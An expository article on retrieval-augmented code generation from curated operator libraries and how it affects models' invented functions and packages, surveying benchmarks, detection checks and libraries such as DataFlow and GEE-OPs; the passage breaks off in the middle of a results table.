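# Retrieval-augmented code generation from curated operator libraries and its effect on hallucinated functions

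## Invented functions and libraries of checked code

Retrieval-augmented code generation is a method of writing programs with a large language model. A search program first looks through a collection of code or documentation for material that fits the request, and the model then writes its code with that material in the prompt. Developers use the method partly to combat a recurring fault. Language models sometimes write an invented function, also known as an API hallucination: a function, method, parameter or package that does not exist. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs.)

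A retrieval system can search a curated operator library, which is a maintained collection of operators. An operator is a self-contained function or class that does one step of work, such as removing duplicate records, and declares its inputs and outputs. People have checked that the operators in the library run and have described them in words so that a search can find them.

### An illustration: near-duplicate records

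In a made-up example, a company has a table of product descriptions, each with an id number, and many of them are nearly identical. Someone asks a model for code that finds records at least 0.9 similar to one another and keeps only the one with the smallest id. Similarity here is the number of distinct words two descriptions share, divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. If record 12 has ten distinct words and record 31 has the same text with one of those words removed, they share nine words out of ten, so their similarity is exactly 0.9 and the code should drop record 31.

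The table sits in pandas, a widely used data library for the Python language. With only the request to go on, the model writes:

```python
df.drop_near_duplicates(subset=["text"], threshold=0.9, keep="smallest_id")
```

The line is easy to read, but pandas has no such method, so Python stops with an error when it reaches the line. The nearest real method is `drop_duplicates`, which removes only exact matches. None of its four documented parameters sets a similarity threshold, and its `keep` parameter accepts only "first", "last" or False. The model's line therefore contains an invented method, an invented parameter and an invented value for a real parameter.

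If the model had called `drop_duplicates` instead, the program would have run without errors but left record 31 in the table. That would be a failure, but the model would not have invented anything. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It counts non-existent libraries, functions and parameters as hallucinations, along with wrong data types, but excludes syntax errors, which it likens to bad grammar. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because many experiments record only whether code runs or whether a task succeeds.

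### Why a model writes a name that does not exist

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to reproduce the distribution of a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this goal leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof uses the text generator as a judge. Let $V$ be the set of plausible strings that are valid, $E$ the set of plausible strings that are errors, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model gives to string $x$. The judge accepts $x$ as valid whenever $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Give it a mixture that is half valid strings and half random errors, and let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share it gets wrong. The rate at which the model itself generates errors then satisfies

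$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the proof's authors argue is small after this stage. In words, if a model's probabilities do not separate true strings from false ones, the model will generate false ones. Their standard case is birthdays, which follow no pattern and for which each person has 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

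The argument by Kalai and colleagues was not about function names and applies to them only in part. The form of a name is predictable, since pandas has `drop_duplicates`, `duplicated` and many other methods named with short English words. But which well-formed names the library's developers chose is much closer to an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. For example, `drop_near_duplicates` has the right form but is not a pandas method, and ruling it out requires a good memory of the list of methods.

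According to the same account, later training does not remove the habit, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise the score. Code tests work the same way, since an empty function fails just like one with an invented call.

Models usually see common functions often enough in training to call them correctly, but they often get rare ones wrong. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, gave models 622 short tasks, each needing one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and counted how often each function occurred in a large public collection of code. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, wrote a valid call for 94% of the common functions and 39% of those with ten occurrences or fewer. In one task that needed a function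 Amazon had only recently released, the open model StarCoder2-15B called a function that does not exist. Such an error can spread, because later lines of code rely on that function's output.

Libraries also change after a model's training ends, and the training text mixes code for many versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three scientific Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. These lower scores are limited evidence of invention, because when the models chose a wrong function, it was most often a real one from the same library. Newer GPT models also invented function names much less than older ones. Models did worse on parameters. When asked to recite a function's full parameter list from memory, they gave names that no tracked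 version contained at rates of 7 to 42%, depending on the model and library. A few of these names may be legitimate, because some functions accept parameters that their headers do not list.

Cipollone and colleagues also give a reason not to let the model decide when to look up documentation. A coding agent, a model that can run tools over several steps, consults documentation only when something signals a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs produces no such signal.

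A function may also be private to a company, so public text contains neither its name nor any example of its use. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes a sharp drop in performance on such libraries. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 60 studies, lists private code among the settings where hallucination is more likely. If the company in the example already had its own function for removing near-duplicates, the model could get the function's name right only by luck.

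Sometimes the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), nearly all of the 17 models fabricated code when asked to use plausible-looking fictional packages, so the problem is not limited to old or small models.

### Retrieval in two steps

Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a collection for text relevant to a request and adding that text to the model's prompt before it answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, set the process out for functions. Let $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ be a set of documents, one for each function, and let $q$ be the request, or query. A search program computes a similarity score $\mathrm{sim}(q, d_i)$ for every document, ranks them, and keeps the $k$ highest, known as the top-k:

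$$R_k(q) = \text{the } k \text{ documents in } D \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{sim}(q, d_i)$$

The model then generates code $c$ from those documents plus the query:

$$c \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}\big(R_k(q),\, q\big)$$

The score can rest on shared words or on vectors that a neural network computes from each text.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *DocPrompting*, wrote the same thing as a probability, which brings out what the method gives up. In principle the probability of a piece of code is a sum over every subset $S$ of the documents that the search might have picked:

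$$P(c \mid D, q) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} P(c \mid S, q)\, P(S \mid D, q)$$

No computer can go through all the subsets, so in practice systems keep only the term for the most probable set, which is the one the search returns. If that set lacks the needed function, no other set can make up for it.

Here is the near-duplicate task again, this time with a library.

The company's library holds 200 operators. One of them, `similarity_dedup`, goes through the records in order of id and drops any record whose similarity to an already kept record reaches a threshold. Its entry contains a written description, the code, and a specification that gives the function's name and its required and optional arguments. The required arguments are the table, the name of the text column and the name of the id column. The threshold is optional and defaults to 0.8. Before the operator went into the library, someone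 ran it on a small table with a known answer.

The search compares the request with the 200 descriptions. With $k = 3$, it returns `similarity_dedup` and two other operators, one that removes exact duplicates and one that sorts a table by a column. Only `similarity_dedup` is needed. The search returns the other two because their descriptions share words with the request.

The prompt now contains the request and three library entries, code included. The code serves as an exemplar, a piece of working code for the model to imitate; DataGovAgent, the system that Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DataGovBench*, built for cleaning data, uses its retrieved operators in this way. The model writes:

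```python
clean = similarity_dedup(df, text_column="text", id_column="id", threshold=0.9)
```

The model could also have copied the operator's code and edited it, but the edited copy would be new code that nobody had checked. Calling the operator leaves the checked code unchanged.

Finally, the program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, on a table that includes records 12 and 31. The checks catch different mistakes. Looking up each name in a list of real functions would expose `drop_near_duplicates` before anything ran. A missing argument would stop the run. A call to the real `drop_duplicates` would pass the lookup and run without error, and only a comparison with the known answer would show that record 31 was still there. If the model had omitted the threshold, the comparison would reveal the mistake only if the test table contained a pair of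 records with a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9.

The check is worthwhile because a model can misuse a function even when the prompt describes it correctly. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact specifications of every function a task needed. One older model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, still called a function with one argument when its specification listed three. They also put a library's complete documentation into the prompt of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and had it write 200 exercises with solutions. Of these, 46% had obvious runtime errors, often because the code called functions that did not exist or misused real ones. Newer models may well do better, but *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) also questions whether models follow the documentation they receive when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

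### Early history, 2021 to 2023

The first papers used models far weaker than those of 2026, and their scores are of historical interest only. Their designs have lasted better.

In *Retrieval Augmented Code Generation and Summarization*, Parvez, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) searched about 1.4 million Java and Python functions from public projects and added the best matches to the request before a model generated code. They reasoned that programmers look up and adapt old code, and that a model might benefit from doing the same. On one set of Java tasks, the share of outputs identical to the reference answer rose from 18.6% to 23.4%. They did not count invented functions.

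DocPrompting searches documentation instead of code because a new function usually has documentation from the day of its release, while examples of its use come later. Zhou and colleagues rearranged a set of Python questions so that each test question needed at least one function absent from the training questions. Retrieved documentation raised the share of these unseen functions that the model CodeT5 named correctly from 9% to 18%, and supplying the ideal documents raised it to 64%. Retrieval also produced a new error. When asked to write a table to a file without its column names, the model correctly called `to_csv` but added the argument `skiprows`. That argument belongs to `read_csv`, whose documentation the search had also returned.

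In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on requests with a retrieved document attached, using 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from public collections. They also distinguished an "entirely imagined tool", a call that matches nothing in the database, from a real call that is wrong for the request. Retrieval mostly replaced the first kind of error with the second when a simple word-matching search supplied GPT-4 with documents for one of the collections. GPT-4's imagined calls fell from 37% to 11%, but its wrong real calls rose from 25% to 53%, and its overall accuracy dropped slightly.

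### Library, documentation and repository

Most of this early work searched public documentation or public code, which differ from a curated operator library. In the near-duplicate task, for example, the best match in the pandas documentation is `drop_duplicates`, which exists and runs but does the wrong job. Documentation covers what a package's developers chose to write, and because it is separate from the code, a page may describe a different version from the one on the user's machine. In a curated library, the description comes with code that someone has run and that was written for the step the company needs. However, a curated library covers fewer tasks. A library of 200 operators has no operator for a step that nobody has added, whereas the documentation of public packages covers tens of thousands of functions.

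Searching a project's own repository does find private functions and local conventions, but it returns whatever code is there, good or bad. For the near-duplicate task, that might be an old script that fixes the threshold at 0.8, keeps the longest description instead of the smallest id, and works only if another file has run first. Nobody has declared the script's inputs or tested it on its own, and a model that imitates it will copy its quirks. A team that extracts the useful functions from its repository, tests each one, and documents its inputs and outputs has started a curated operator library.

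## How invented functions are counted and how common they are

A model can get a function call wrong in three ways, and papers often combine them into one number. For the near-duplicate task, it might call `drop_near_duplicates`, which does not exist. It might call the company's `similarity_dedup` but leave out the required id column. Or it might call `drop_duplicates`, which exists and runs but removes only exact copies.

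Jain and colleagues sorted the failures on CloudAPIBench, their collection of 622 cloud-function tasks, into the same three classes: a non-existent function, an invalid call to the right function, and a real function that does not do the job. Only some invalid calls contain inventions, because the class includes missing arguments as well as parameters that the function does not accept. In one example, the open model CodeGemma-7B called a common Amazon function correctly except that it passed `LifecycleHookToken` instead of the real parameter, `LifecycleActionToken`.

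Definitions of hallucination also differ. The survey by Gao and colleagues counts any well-formed code that does the wrong thing, fails to execute or departs from the request, so a call to a real function such as `drop_duplicates` would qualify if it were the wrong one for the task. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for names that the documentation does not contain, and classifies a valid but wrong function as misuse.

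*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collected faults in AI-written code from repositories, chat logs and interviews with developers. It lists 68 non-existent functions or attributes, 36 wrong choices of function and 32 calls with wrong parameters. These are counts of collected faults, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

### What each check catches

The table below shows four lines that a model might write for the near-duplicate task and which checks would expose the mistake. In the last column, the tester compares the output with a known answer for a small table containing records 12 and 31, whose descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 but are not identical.

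| The model's line | Look up the name | Bind to a stub | Static check of names | Run the code | Compare with known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `drop_near_duplicates` (invented) | catches | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| `similarity_dedup` without the id column | misses | catches | misses | catches | catches |
| `drop_duplicates` (real, unsuitable) | misses | catches | misses | misses | catches |
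| `similarity_dedup` without the threshold | misses | misses | misses | misses | catches only if a pair lies between 0.8 and 0.9 |

Looking up function names in a list is the check that takes the least effort. Besides the weaknesses in the table, a flat list does not record which object a function belongs to. In pandas, `unique` works on a single column but not on a whole DataFrame, so `df.unique()` fails even though `unique` is on the list.

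For CloudAPIBench, Jain and colleagues bound each call to a stub, an empty function with the same header as the real one. The stub for the company's operator would be:

```python
def similarity_dedup(table, text_column, id_column, threshold=0.8):
    pass
```

Python matches the call's arguments to this header and raises an error if one is missing or unknown, so nothing has to run in a real cloud account. The valid invocation rate is the share of calls that bind, meaning their arguments fit the header. The check ignores what the arguments contain, so a call that swaps the text column and the id column still binds. The tester also has to decide in advance which function is right. A few CloudAPIBench tasks had several suitable functions, which the researchers listed by hand. A model that solved the near-duplicate task with a good loop of its own would score zero.

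Static checking examines code without running it. The Hallucination Inspector, from April 2026, does this for Android code in which a model has replaced outdated calls. The tool first builds a table of every class, constant and method in the official Android documentation, including inherited methods, and then parses the model's code. For a chain of calls, it finds the type of the leftmost object and looks up the next method under that type. If the method is there, the tool repeats the step with the type that the method returns. If not, it flags the method as invented.

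Following types in this way exposes real names used in the wrong place as well as made-up ones. In one example, a model had to update a call that sets the type of an audio stream. Its new code used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, and the method `setStreamType`, which exists but belongs to an older class.

Tileria and colleagues had two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Codestral-22B, update 51 pieces of code, and labelled the results by hand. Qwen got 32 wrong, 26 of them with an invented name. Codestral got 36 wrong, but only 21 contained an invention, so counting every failure as an invention would overstate its total by about 70%. The tool found 73% of the inventions in Qwen's code and 90% in Codestral's, and everything it flagged was a true invention. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases. The tool mainly missed wrong argument types and invented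 signatures for callbacks, which are functions that the app supplies for Android to call.

Two popular shortcuts did much worse at detecting invented functions. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, only 67% of the functions it flagged as invented in Qwen's code were actually invented, and 50% in Codestral's. CodeBLEU, which scores how closely code resembles a reference answer, had a median of 0.84 for Qwen's code with inventions and 0.83 for its code without them, because a single wrong name barely changes the text.

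The Android tool can read the types of most variables from declarations in the Java code, whereas a Python checker for the near-duplicate task would have to infer from earlier lines that `df` is a pandas table. Static checks also miss faults that appear only when a program runs, so *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), which deals with deep-learning programs, uses a static check to count invented functions and misused parameters separately and then runs the programs.

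Many experiments report only execution results. The runnable rate is the share of generated programs that run without an uncaught error. It can miss invented functions because Python looks for a function only when it reaches the line that calls it. If the model calls an invented function such as `drop_near_duplicates` only in a branch for tables of over a million rows, a test on a small table will never reach it. The runnable rate can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a misspelled file name. The task success rate, the share of tasks whose output fully meets the stated goal, catches more mistakes but does not identify their cause. It can also rise simply because the model writes its own loops instead of calling a library.

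### Invented functions in 2024 and 2026

CloudAPIBench dates from July 2024 and its scores are out of date, but few other tests separate the three failures so clearly. Each task is an unfinished piece of Python that imports the cloud software, sets up the variables, describes the next step in a comment and stops just before the call. Jain and colleagues grouped the functions by how often their names occur in public code: up to 10 times (rare), 11 to 100 times (medium) or more than 100 times (frequent). They varied the number of required arguments within each group so that difficulty would not depend only on rarity. The prompt contained only the task, since the retrieval experiments came later.

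The last column of this table combines their overall failure rates with their breakdown of the failures.

| Model | Valid calls, frequent functions | Valid calls, medium | Valid calls, rare | Rare-function tasks with a non-existent function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 33% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% | 35% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% | 42% |
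| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% | 47% |

GPT-4o failed on 61% of the rare functions. It called a non-existent function on 33%, misused the right function on 21%, and chose a wrong real function on 8%. The models differed less in how often they invented functions than in how often they made valid calls. CodeGemma-7B made a third as many valid calls to rare functions as GPT-4o, but only about 45% more calls to non-existent functions.

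In a November 2026 measurement, current models still invented functions when the library was obscure. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) had four models turn plain-language descriptions into rules for Android Lint, a tool that scans app code for faults. It counted an invention whenever the compiler reported an unresolved name or an invalid override (a program's own version of an inherited method) in Lint's programming interface. This happened in 41% of the attempts by Kimi K2.7 Code, 40% of Qwen's, 25% of Gemini's and 17% of Claude's. With a code skeleton in the prompt, the rates fell to 28%, 22% and 14% for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini, but Claude's rose to 23%.

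These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 33%, because each attempt is a whole program with many chances to go wrong, while a CloudAPIBench task needs one call. These figures may also be a little high, because a model that forgets to import a real class can trigger the same compiler message as one that invents a class.

A model's familiarity with the library seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. *DeepGroundRepair*'s programs contained 0.10 invented functions per ten files for TensorFlow, a widely used deep-learning library, and 3.33 for the less common PaddlePaddle. Cipollone and colleagues saw improvement in newer GPT models on well-known scientific libraries, but this improvement therefore probably carries over poorly to a company's private operators.

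### Invented packages

Invented packages are easier to count than invented functions because public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, list the real packages. The first large study of invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025), covered 16 models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 13 were open models: CodeLlama in three sizes and a Python version, DeepSeek Coder in three sizes, WizardCoder and its Python version, Magicoder, Mistral, Mixtral and OpenChat.

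The models wrote 576,000 pieces of code and named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the names came from two other prompts. The researchers showed each model its own code and asked which packages it needed, and separately asked which packages the original task would need.

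Many of the invented package names recurred. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% appeared in all ten reruns and 39% appeared in none.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, inventing 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4.09%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.77%, DeepSeek V3.2 at 4.80% and GPT-5.4-mini at 5.02%.

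Rates have therefore fallen steeply for open models, if DeepSeek V3.2 is representative, and hardly at all for commercial ones. The best of the five matches GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is loose because Churilov collected names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models, and removed several kinds of false alarm that had raised the rates by about a quarter. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Models released after March 2026 may do better.

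The choice of unit also changes the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, 2.15%, mainly because it gave no usable code, and so named no packages, for 32% of the prompts.

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, built a score that takes this into account. For each task they take a reference set $R$ of real packages whose descriptions resemble that of the package behind the task. If $G$ is the set of packages that the model names, then

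$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model names four packages and two of them are among the five in the reference set, its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.4 and its utility about 0.44. An empty answer scores zero. An unsuitable real package lowers the score as much as an invented one, so the invention rate is also needed. Similar descriptions are only a rough sign that a package would do the job.

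The same paper found that earlier counts had wrongly treated Python's built-in modules, such as `math`, as inventions because they appear in no registry. This error raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no built-in modules among the suspect names, but did find many correct import statements, because the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, a programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`.

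How often models invent packages also depends heavily on the prompt. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, the invention rates of small open models rose by up to 45 points, reaching 81 to 95% for Ruby. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used ordinary prompts from real chat users, found fewer invented packages in newer models' code than in code from the GPT-3.5 era, and most of the remaining names occurred only once.

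### Why a package that exists can still be the wrong one

Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker can look for a package name that models keep inventing, publish malicious code under it and wait for developers to install it. Once the package is published, a registry lookup finds it, even though models invented the name.

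All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. So far, few people seem to have registered such names. A list of the shared names was accidentally public for six months, but over about the same period only 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names were registered, and the published names were registered no more often than the others. At least one of the 25 carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

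A package can also be harmless but wrong for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that models suggest, `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula` and `haystack`, and found all of them on PyPI. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`, but the package named `tabula` formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

The four names come from *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 24 August 2026). Raj and Sahu combined a PyPI lookup with a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry entry, and ran the combination mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Half of the 179 package names that the system flagged as hallucinated were already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have missed them.

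That half is probably too high. The system collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and `import faiss` is the correct line for a program that uses the package `faiss-cpu`. The same holds for `PIL`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages, and the paper corrects for import names only when PyPI has no package of that name. The classifier is also easy to fool, because about 82% of its signal comes from the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, and an attacker can supply both.

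A lookup can reject good code too. For example, `@ember/service` is a valid import in JavaScript programs that use the Ember framework, but it is not a separate package on npm. Schipper also checked the 34 package names that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, a private package of Schipper's.

The company's `similarity_dedup` would fail a public lookup for the same reason. A checker for the company's code needs the library's own list of operators and their specifications, but it would still accept a valid call to an operator that does the wrong job.

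## Building the library and keeping it correct

Such a checker gets its list of operators from the library's entries, which also supply the search and the prompt. An error in an entry can therefore pass straight into the generated code.

### What one entry holds

A full entry for the company's near-duplicate filter might begin like this:

```yaml
name: similarity_dedup
version: 1.2.0
description: >
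  Removes near-duplicate records from a table. The similarity of two
  records is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the
  number of distinct words in either. Goes through the records in order
  of id and drops any record too similar to one already kept.
  For exact copies only, use exact_dedup.
arguments:
  table: pandas DataFrame, required
  text_column: name of the column to compare, required
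  id_column: name of the column with the id numbers, required
  threshold: number above 0 and up to 1, optional, default 0.8
reads: text_column (text), id_column (whole numbers)
returns: DataFrame with the same columns, sorted by id
tested_with: Python 3.12, pandas 2.3
```

Next comes the code:

```python
def similarity_dedup(table, text_column, id_column, threshold=0.8):
    ordered = table.sort_values(id_column)
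    kept_rows, kept_words = [], []
    for row, text in enumerate(ordered[text_column]):
        words = set(text.lower().split())
        if all(len(words & w) / len(words | w) < threshold for w in kept_words):
            kept_rows.append(row)
            kept_words.append(words)
    return ordered.iloc[kept_rows]
```

The last part is an example with a known answer:

```python
products = pd.DataFrame({
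    "id": [31, 12, 40],
    "text": ["red cotton shirt with long sleeves and two pockets",
             "red cotton shirt with long sleeves and two front pockets",
             "steel kettle"]})
result = similarity_dedup(products, "text", "id", threshold=0.9)
assert list(result["id"]) == [12, 40]
```

The description uses words that a request is likely to contain, and its last line points to the operator a search could most easily confuse with this one. The name and arguments form the specification. The "reads" and "returns" lines let a program check whether two operators fit together. The example shows the model a correct call, and maintainers can run it as a test. The version numbers matter once the code or pandas changes.

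### DataFlow, a library written by hand

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DataFlow*, describe a library of nearly 200 operators that prepare text for training language models. Most of the operators call a language model themselves, and a few use fixed rules or small models. The library sorts them by what they do to a table in which each row is one example:

| Group | Effect on the table | Name ends in | Example |
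|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | adds a column, or adds rows | `Generator` or `RowGenerator` | write an answer to each question |
| Evaluate | scores each row, or the whole table | `SampleEvaluator` or `DatasetEvaluator` | rate the difficulty of maths problems |
| Filter | removes rows | | drop examples with wrong answers |
| Refine | edits text within a column | `Refiner` | remove web addresses and emojis |

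A near-duplicate filter belongs in the Filter group. Every operator has the same two-step interface. The programmer fixes its settings when creating it, and then passes the shared table and the column names to its `run` method. If the company's operator followed this pattern, a call would look like this:

```python
dedup = NearDuplicateFilter(threshold=0.9)
dedup.run(storage, input_text_key="text", input_id_key="id")
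```

Because each call names the columns it reads and writes, DataFlow's `compile()` function can work out which operators depend on which before anything runs. If one operator writes a column called `clean_text` and the next tries to read `text_clean`, `compile()` reports the missing column, along with every other such error in the pipeline. This saves money, since a pipeline that fails halfway may already have made thousands of paid calls to a language model. But `compile()` can't detect a wrong operator if its columns happen to match.

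Liang and colleagues also try to keep the number of operators manageable. A small, stable set of core operators covers the general cases, and most specialised operators are core operators with particular settings. The instructions that operators send to a language model are stored separately, in more than 90 templates, so one operator with two templates can generate database queries for both SQLite and MySQL. Outside developers can publish more operators as Python packages, and an agent included with DataFlow can write new ones.

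Data-Juicer, a library from the Chinese company Alibaba, is older than DataFlow and about the same size. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-Juicer 2.0* that it grew from about 50 operators, all for text, to more than 150, and its documentation now lists over 200. Nearly three quarters of the operators added in version 2.0 handle images, video or audio, whereas DataFlow mostly converts other material to text before working on it. About 90% of Data-Juicer's operators edit or filter single examples.

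In their comparison of the two, Liang and colleagues describe Data-Juicer as mainly a tool for filtering and cleaning, which users control through configuration files. That description was already somewhat out of date, because version 2.0 had added about 50 operators for creating and varying data, and programmers could call its operators directly from Python.

Data-Juicer also has operators for removing duplicates, some based on MinHash, which estimates the similarity of two texts from short numerical fingerprints. MinHash is much faster on large tables than comparing every pair of records. But an estimate can fall slightly below the true value, so a filter set at 0.9 might keep both record 12 and record 31. A company that adopts such an operator should note this limitation in the operator's description.

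### Mining a library from existing scripts

Writing 200 entries by hand takes a lot of work, and a platform with years of user code offers another source. Google Earth Engine is a cloud service for analysing satellite images, and its users write scripts that call its more than 1,300 built-in functions. Researchers at Wuhan University mined these scripts twice in late 2024. *Geo-FuB* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looked for groups of functions that users often combine, and *GEE-OPs* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) built a fuller knowledge base. Both papers call the functions operators. Neither project wrote or tested new functions, so their libraries consist of knowledge about how to use existing ones.

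Both projects began by parsing each script into a syntax tree, in which every function call is a node and its arguments are branches. The line `Map.addLayer(image.clip(region))` becomes a call to `addLayer` with a call to `clip` beneath it. A program can then detect that the output of `clip` goes into `addLayer`, regardless of how the user formatted the code.

For GEE-OPs, removing scripts that did not parse because of syntax errors reduced the number from 295,943 to 234,067. This check does not catch invented functions. For example, `image.removeClouds()` parses, although Earth Engine has no function of that name.

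The next step was to count pairs of operators. Geo-FuB's 154,075 scripts contained 3,317 different pairs. GEE-OPs also labels each pair as sequential (one operator uses the other's output), nested (one sits inside a loop or condition that the other controls) or parallel (neither needs the other). It marks two neighbouring statements as parallel if they have no operators in common. Read literally, this rule would miss the paper's own example of parallel work, in which a script applies the same functions to two images.

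Frequent-pattern mining then finds larger groups of operators. Suppose there are five scripts and four operators: `filterDate` keeps images from a given period, `filterBounds` keeps images of a given area, `updateMask` hides unwanted pixels, and `clip` cuts an image to a boundary.

| Script | `filterDate` | `filterBounds` | `updateMask` | `clip` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | yes | | yes |
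| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | | | yes |
| 5 | | | yes | yes |

The support of a group $X$ is the share of scripts that contain all of it:

$$\text{support}(X) = \frac{\text{number of scripts containing } X}{\text{number of scripts}}$$

With a minimum support of 0.6, a group must occur in at least three of the five scripts. Each of the four operators meets this threshold on its own. Of the six possible pairs, only `filterDate` with `filterBounds` and `filterDate` with `clip` occur three times. The Apriori algorithm, which Geo-FuB uses, saves work by not counting the group of `filterDate`, `filterBounds` and `clip`. That group cannot be frequent because `filterBounds` and `clip` occur together only twice. GEE-OPs uses a faster algorithm, FP-Growth, which stores the counts in a compact tree.

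The mined patterns also include a confidence value. All three scripts with `filterBounds` contain `filterDate`, so the confidence that `filterDate` accompanies `filterBounds` is 1. The confidence that `filterBounds` accompanies `filterDate` is 0.75, because script 4 uses `filterDate` without `filterBounds`. A model that has written one operator can use these values to choose the next.

At a minimum support of 0.05, Geo-FuB found 4,350 frequent groups of operators. The most common size was four operators, with 1,202 groups, and the largest had ten.

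Geo-FuB's published pseudocode adds up pair counts instead of counting the scripts that use the whole group, so three operators could qualify as a group even if no script used all three. GEE-OPs lists ten sample patterns, and the support of each is a multiple of 1/78 (4/78 rounds to 0.0513, for instance, and 19/78 to 0.2436). This suggests that the algorithm ran on a table of 78 records, not on the scripts.

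GEE-OPs stores its results in four tables:

| Table | Rows | What each row holds |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1,374 | an operator's name, description, output type and parameters |
| Frequency | 8,074 | two operators, their relationship and how often it occurs |
| Patterns | 52,851 | operators that often occur together, with support and confidence |
| Chains | 211,659 | the order of operators in one script |

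The syntax table comes from the official documentation rather than the scripts. This matters because Geo-FuB's pairs covered only 322 of the platform's 1,395 operators. Jain and colleagues found that models do worst on rare functions, and scripts contain little or nothing about those. Even the syntax table has less detail than the entry for `similarity_dedup`. The table's row for an edge detector, for example, lists the input image, a threshold and a smoothing setting with its default, but no version number or example call.

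### How accurate the mined knowledge is

The researchers tested GEE-OPs by comparing the operator relationships their program extracted from 30 scripts with those that experts had marked by hand. Precision and recall both averaged 0.93. Accuracy, defined as correct relationships divided by all those that either the experts or the program marked, averaged 0.87, although the abstract gives it as over 90%. The chains averaged between 0.79 and 0.89 on four measures of similarity to the experts' versions. These figures show that the program reads scripts fairly well, but the test did not check whether the scripts use the operators well.

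Geo-FuB's headline accuracy, 88.89%, measures how well it labels the purpose of frequent operator groups, judged against expert labels. GPT-4 summarised what each script does, and experts reduced these summaries to 21 purposes, such as masking images or exporting data. Four language models then voted on the purpose of each frequent group. Hou and colleagues checked the labels of 150 groups, after leaving out those whose purpose was ambiguous. A wrong label still earned points if it was close in meaning to the right one, so the share of fully correct labels must be lower than 88.89%. Hou and colleagues did not test whether Geo-FuB improves generated code. Geo-FuB also leaves out the order of operators and their parameters.

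In the test of GEE-OPs, three models wrote code for 20 Earth Engine tasks, first from the request alone and then with material retrieved from the four tables.

| Model | Code runs, without → with | Output correct, without → with |
|---|---|---|
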